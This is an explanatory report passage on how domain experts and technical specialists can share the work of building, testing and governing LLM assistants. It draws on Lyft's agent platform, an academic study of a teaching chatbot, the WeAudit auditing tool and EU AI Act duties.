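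These judgments rest more on how the changes work than on records of what non-specialists have broken. The slider studies recruited people who already used AI tools regularly and gave them short writing tasks on small models. In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers built the training files themselves, often to cause problems. The most useful missing figures are how many correct answers become wrong after a typical prompt edit by a non-specialist, and how many of those errors the editor notices before release. Platforms that save old versions of prompts could measure the first by running a few hundred questions through the versions before and after each edit, but they would have to ask the people who made the edits about the second.

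## How the work can be divided between specialists and users

The personnel officer who knows the leave policy can't test a fine-tuned model, and an evaluation specialist who can test it may not know the policy. The fourth view is that they should divide the job between them, which requires deciding who does each step.

OpenAI sets out this view in its primer for business leaders. A small team of domain experts and technical staff first writes down what the system is for, then goes through each decision the system will make and describes what counts as success and what to avoid. The result is a "golden set" of dozens of example inputs, each paired with the output the organisation's most skilled experts would want. The officer's golden set might pair "What happens if I fall ill on holiday?" with the reply her most experienced colleague would send.

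The team keeps adding to the test set after launch. It logs conversations, samples them on a schedule and sends ambiguous or high-stakes ones to an expert, whose verdicts become new test cases. The expert audits the model judge and also reads the logs directly, so she never relies on the pass rate alone.

OpenAI says it has seen this framework succeed in many situations, but it reports no results and acknowledges that there are no definitive processes yet. It leaves companies to decide how many replies the expert should audit and who makes the final decision when she and the engineers disagree.

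### Lyft's self-serve platform

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, built a platform on which operations staff and product managers can create AI agents themselves. Its support system handles about 270,000 interactions a month with riders and drivers, according to LangChain's *Customer Experience (CX) Agents in Production* (2026). Before the platform, domain experts described how an agent should behave, machine-learning engineers turned the description into prompts and settings, and the two groups went back and forth for weeks. In *Let Domain Experts Build the Agents*, Lorica (2026) interviewed two of the people behind the platform, Akshay Sharma and Nick Ung, and raised the drawback that domain experts may not understand data. Sharma named faster development as one of the biggest benefits.

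*How Lyft Built a Self-Serve AI Agent Platform with LangGraph and LangSmith*, a May 2026 guest post for LangChain by Sharma's team, describes how Lyft divides the work between product managers and engineers. A product manager can create an agent for drivers' tax questions by writing a prompt and a configuration file. Engineers remain responsible for the parts that every agent shares: the routing of each request to the right agent, the connections to Lyft's other systems, the memory of each conversation, and the safety checks that run on every turn before the agent composes a reply. They also still build whole agents for complicated, high-stakes work, such as drivers' damage claims, which involve photographs and fraud detection.

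Lyft expected the platform to be the hard part, but the prompts were harder. The experts knew their subjects and still wrote prompts that worked only when the customer behaved as expected. An expert would explain how to handle a disputed fare but not what to do if the driver changed the subject, or would write "be empathetic" without saying what that meant. Lyft now has them fill in a template with five parts:

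1. Who the agent is, which users it serves and on what topic.
2. Its main objective, in verbs more concrete than "help" or "handle".
3. What it should and shouldn't deal with, and where to send everything else.
4. Numbered steps, each with a condition for starting it, instructions for every "if", and a way to finish.
5. Rules on wording, with example phrases.

A prompt must also pass a checklist before Lyft activates it. The officer's repair would probably fail it, because she told her assistant to ask which country the employee works in but didn't say what to do if he doesn't answer or splits his week between the two offices.

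In May, Lyft was still building software to do part of this review. When an expert finishes a prompt, fixed rules catch mechanical faults such as misspellings and duplicate names. A language model then looks for contradictory instructions, points where a conversation has no way out, and weaknesses to prompt injection, in which someone's text tricks the model into following new instructions. Any violation blocks the prompt, but the expert sees the reason on screen and can fix the problem without an engineer. Spreading specialist knowledge this way takes little effort, since an engineer has to write each rule only once. But the software checks only the text of the prompt, which Neumann and colleagues found is a poor guide to how a model will behave. It also can't detect whether a policy in the prompt is out of date.

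Formally, Lyft uses a score to decide whether an agent is ready. Before launch, a language model plays the customer in complete conversations with the agent, which goes forward only if it meets a quality threshold. The agent then serves 5% to 10% of real traffic, and language models grade a sample of those conversations before Lyft extends the agent to everyone. Neither of LangChain's two articles gives the threshold or names the person who sets it.

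Domain experts have considerable influence over the score, though. Lyft started with general measures such as helpfulness, but nobody knew what to do about a helpfulness score of 0.5. Operations and quality staff then helped to write narrower criteria. Under one of these, when a customer asks for a human, the agent should try once more to help, then hand over if the customer asks again. The agent fails if it hands over at the first request or refuses the second. An engineer might never have thought of this rule, and engineering knowledge can't settle whether it treats customers fairly.

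Product managers can also set up model judges themselves. Neither article mentions requiring someone other than an agent's builder to write its test, so the agent and its test could share the same blind spot.

*Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026) recommends checking each judge against about 100 examples that people have marked as pass or fail, with roughly 40 held back for the final check. That is a reasonable start, but if a fifth of those 40 are marked as fail, there are only eight failing examples, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity reliably.

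Their talk also describes a mistake that took both kinds of knowledge to fix. In Lyft's first simulations, over 90% of conversations passed because the model playing the customer explained its problem patiently in complete sentences. Anyone on the support team could presumably have pointed out that real customers are often angry and explain very little. But building a more realistic customer required technical staff, who fine-tuned a model on real messages. Scores then fell, though the speakers don't say by how much.

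Lyft reports that a new agent now takes about two weeks to develop, compared with six months for its first driver agent. It also says that the share of issues AI resolves has risen by 16% since it launched a few agents on the platform, and that hallucinations and contradictions have fallen by 20%. These are Lyft's own figures, published by the company whose software it uses. The development times compare simple later agents with Lyft's first, and Lyft credits the fall in hallucinations to guardrails, which its engineers presumably built. Lyft doesn't compare the failure rates of agents that experts and engineers wrote for similar problems, which would be the most useful comparison.

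At Fastweb + Vodafone, an Italian telecoms company, software grades the customer chatbot's replies overnight, business staff review the results, and the technical team changes the prompts. This leaves the editing to people who know how prompts go wrong, but it keeps the kind of intermediary that Lyft wanted to remove. LangChain reports a resolution rate of 82% for this chatbot and 35% for Lyft's system. These figures are weak evidence of which arrangement is better, because Lyft counts only issues that its AI solves from end to end, and the two companies' customers have different problems.

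### Inside a team building a teaching chatbot

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcuts that company case studies rarely discuss. It could do so because one of the researchers joined a development team for 12 weeks in 2025 and recorded 70.8 hours of observation. Three developers at a private American university were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Their domain experts were consultants who give lecturers this advice in person.

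The developers wanted recordings of real consultations, but recording might have damaged the trust of lecturers who came for confidential advice. They staged a few conversations instead, but these needed too much cleaning up. Then they built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts, paid by the hour, typed advice to it, producing over 130 conversations. These were too few for fine-tuning, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style. They ran out of time to check the synthetic conversations directly, so they looked only at how the chatbot performed after training on them.

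For the grading criteria, the developers first adapted online advice about good consultations, and found the result too generic. They then held three workshops of an hour and a half, each with two experts, who went through four steps:

1. They heard what the criteria were for and how a model judge would use them.
2. They revised the developers' draft.
3. They compared the judge's ratings of some chatbot replies with their own opinions.
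4. They tried the chatbot themselves.

The third step exposed disagreements, and the experts tried to clarify the wording and rating scales. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether new wording helped, so they made only small edits. One expert suggested changing the criteria live and seeing how the scores changed, which tools like EvalAssist make fairly easy.

Experts were meant to set the standard and the judge to apply it. Experts also rated some replies for comparison, but they found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify every rating. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts thought. They then adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' ratings and the developers' own. The judge was therefore tuned partly to match the developers' estimates of expert opinion. This may have worked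 well enough, but the study gives no figure for how closely the final scores matched what the experts would have given.

The technical lead also thought a criterion might not matter if most replies got perfect scores on it. This makes sense for telling two models apart, which was one of the team's aims. It would be a mistake when deciding whether to release a model, because a criterion such as "never reveals a colleague's medical details" matters even if every version passes.

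The experts' fatigue may also have affected the data. One expert managed only two or three simulated conversations at a time because the problems kept repeating, and started picking the more interesting ones. If others did the same, routine problems are rarer in the data than in the job.

Limited knowledge of AI also caused confusion in the workshops. Experts were supposed to judge the criteria for evaluating the chatbot, but they tended to think about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. One found it hard to remember that "the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were evaluating the criteria". The experts understood their role better once they saw sample scores with the LLM's explanations.

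Training is less likely to settle who owns the knowledge. One consultant described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" while it was trying to take the consultant's job. The experts trusted the university and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether contributions will be used for training, testing or a finished product, and that teams consider licences and credit for the experts. Concerns about ownership also affect the quality of tests, since an expert who suspects that the golden set will be used to replace her has little reason to put her best answers in it.

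The study followed one team and ended before the chatbot went into use. It is good evidence of how such a collaboration can go wrong, but it can't show whether the experts' criteria improved the chatbot.

### Turning users' complaints into reports

Employees who only use the assistant can also find faults that its builders never tested for, but the officer can't tell what to fix from a complaint like "the leave bot is useless". Companies that invite the public to test their systems have the same problem. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a system to help users find harmful behaviour in image generators and report it in a form developers can act on.

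WeAudit's designers began by watching 11 members of the public, ten of them new to image generators, test one called Stable Diffusion. One participant asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects shown with people, and then tried prompts that placed the same man and car in the United States and in Africa. WeAudit shows outputs side by side to support this sort of test. Users then compare their findings with other people's and fill in a structured report, which others can discuss and verify. An early sample report contained the prompt, the image and a sentence on why the image could be harmful.

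The officer could do much the same with a short form. A colleague would enter his exact question, the reply, the office he works in and the answer he thinks is right. He would then ask it again as if he worked at the other office. If the two replies are identical, the assistant is probably ignoring location. A second colleague would repeat the question before she edited anything, because the first reply might have been a one-off.

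People also need encouragement to use what they know. Participants found more when they tested places, jobs and hobbies from their own lives, but most didn't think to do this unprompted. Deng and colleagues cite research by Mack and colleagues in which people with disabilities noticed that image generators showed disabled people mainly in wheelchairs, and as sad and lonely.

In the main study, 45 people used WeAudit for three weeks, and ten industry practitioners then reviewed their reports. Deng and colleagues conclude that the system helped users notice harms they might otherwise have missed and made their testing broader and deeper. The practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine adding WeAudit to their own work. A count of the faults that developers later fixed would be stronger evidence.

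### What the EU AI Act requires

Dividing the work inside a company doesn't divide the legal responsibility in the same way. The EU's AI Act puts duties on "providers", who develop a system or have one developed and then supply it or put it into use under their own name, and on "deployers", who use a system in their work. These duties would normally fall on the officer's employer, not the officer.

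The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the main change for many companies is that the rules for high-risk systems are delayed to 2027 and 2028. For example, the rules for recruitment software will apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, adds that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force.

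A duty on AI literacy is already in force. Under the original Article 4, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it for their role. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, reported in May, before the final vote, that "ensure" would soften to "take measures to support". Under either wording, the company has to do something about the officer's training, but the Act sets no syllabus or number of hours. A company that gave her Copilot Studio and no instruction would struggle to show that it had complied.

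A company that changes somebody else's system can also become its provider. Under Article 25, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A leave assistant that only explains the handbook is unlikely to be high-risk. But the officer could rewrite its system prompt with a few lines of plain English so that it ranks job applicants, which is a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. Once the delayed rules apply, her employer would then have a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment before use.

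Fine-tuning is less likely to make the company the provider of the underlying model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the rough test for a general-purpose model is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Fine-tuning on three hundred examples about leave uses far less than that.

Deployers of high-risk systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A domain expert who can see that a system is wrong but has no power to stop it doesn't qualify.

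### Organisations with no specialist

Lyft had engineers to build a platform, and the university had developers. The officer's company may have neither, and OpenAI's advice to form a small team doesn't help if nobody technical is available to join it.

The platform's owner does part of the specialist's job. Microsoft's engineers maintain the test screens and ready-made graders, much as Lyft's maintain the shared parts of its agents. A common platform can save a lot of work. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* (2026) reports that Toyota needed six engineers and six months to deploy a chatbot before it built such a platform, and one engineer and four days afterwards. But Toyota still needed that engineer, and Microsoft won't notice that the officer made up all her own test questions or that her grader passes replies with the wrong notice period.

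She could pay a specialist for the occasional tasks. In a few days, the specialist could probably plan a sample of questions, write a list of hostile messages, measure the grader's errors with her and check which records the assistant can open. Small employers could also share the cost through a trade association, which would commission one set of attacks and one tested grader for all members to adapt. Each member would still need to measure the grader's errors again on its own policies.

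If she can't get help, she should limit what the assistant does. An assistant that quotes the handbook, names the section and has no access to personnel records can still mislead an employee, but he can check the quotation. It can't reveal a colleague's sick days or book the wrong week. It shouldn't file requests or advise on dismissal until someone qualified has tested it.

### When each side assumes the other has checked

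Suppose the company does hire a specialist. He doesn't check the officer's expected answers because they are about leave, which she knows about. But she copied several from last year's handbook and expected him to catch any mistakes. She hasn't tried any hostile messages because that sounded technical. He thinks she has, because she told him the assistant had been "fully tested".

A second checker can make things worse if each person relaxes because of the other. Suppose one careful person catches 70% of faults and misses 30%. Two such people who miss faults independently would let through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But if each relaxes and catches only 30%, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% get through. Two people do better than one careful person only if each still catches more than about 45%. When the two divide the work by expertise, many faults get only one check anyway, because the specialist's approval doesn't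 show, for example, whether an entitlement is right.

Something like this happened with the teaching chatbot, where neither the experts nor the developers directly checked the synthetic conversations used for training.

LATAM Airlines' travel assistant was classifying 13% of messages as out of scope, and the team assumed, without checking, that people were testing the assistant or asking about unrelated things. When the team read the conversations, it found that 95% of those messages were reasonable requests about matters such as baggage and check-in. After the team added a specialised agent for these requests, the out-of-scope share fell to 1%.

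Ung and Sharma say that evaluation often fails because no one is responsible for acting on a bad result. Lyft's alerts show how this could happen even in a well-run system. Software pages an engineer if more than 5% of runs end in errors or if replies become too slow, but a fluent answer that gives the wrong policy would not trigger either alert. Lyft tracks judges' scores on a dashboard, but in May it was still planning automatic alerts for falling quality, so someone had to check the dashboard to notice a drop.

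The officer and the specialist could avoid most of this with one page of notes. Each would write down what they checked, on which version, and what they didn't check. One named manager would read both lists and have the power to refuse release. They could also test the handover by occasionally planting errors. The specialist would put a wrong entitlement in the replies that the officer reviews, and she would give his grader a reply she knows is bad. If either is approved, that check isn't working.

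### Who can do which task

Few studies have given specialists and non-specialists the same task, so the last column is mostly a judgement based on what each task involves.

| Task | Knowledge it needs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Define a good answer and write expected replies | The field and the organisation's own rules | A domain expert, with a colleague to check the replies |
| Choose test questions | What users really ask, and sampling | A domain expert supplies the questions, and a specialist plans the sample |
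| Read replies and sort the faults | The field, and the habit of looking for omissions | A domain expert, after some practice in error analysis |
| Test with hostile or badly worded messages | How language models fail | A specialist writes the list, and anyone can run it |
| Write a grader's criteria | The field, and how model judges apply instructions | A domain expert and a specialist together |
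| Look for false passes | The field | A domain expert, who judges each reply before seeing the verdict |
| Estimate the true failure rate and its uncertainty | Statistics | A specialist, or a platform that does the calculation |
| Edit the system prompt or add documents | The field, and regression testing | A domain expert, if the assistant only answers questions |
| Fine-tune a model | Machine learning, and tests of honesty, refusals and general ability | A specialist, with examples that a domain expert has reviewed |
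| Let the assistant open records or take actions | Security, and the systems it connects to | An engineer |
| Report faults after launch | Experience of using the assistant | Any user, with a form for the exact question and reply |
| Decide whether a new use is high-risk in law | The AI Act and the system's purpose | A lawyer or compliance officer, before anyone changes the prompt |
| Approve release | The test results, what nobody tested, and the cost of a mistake | One named manager with the power to refuse |
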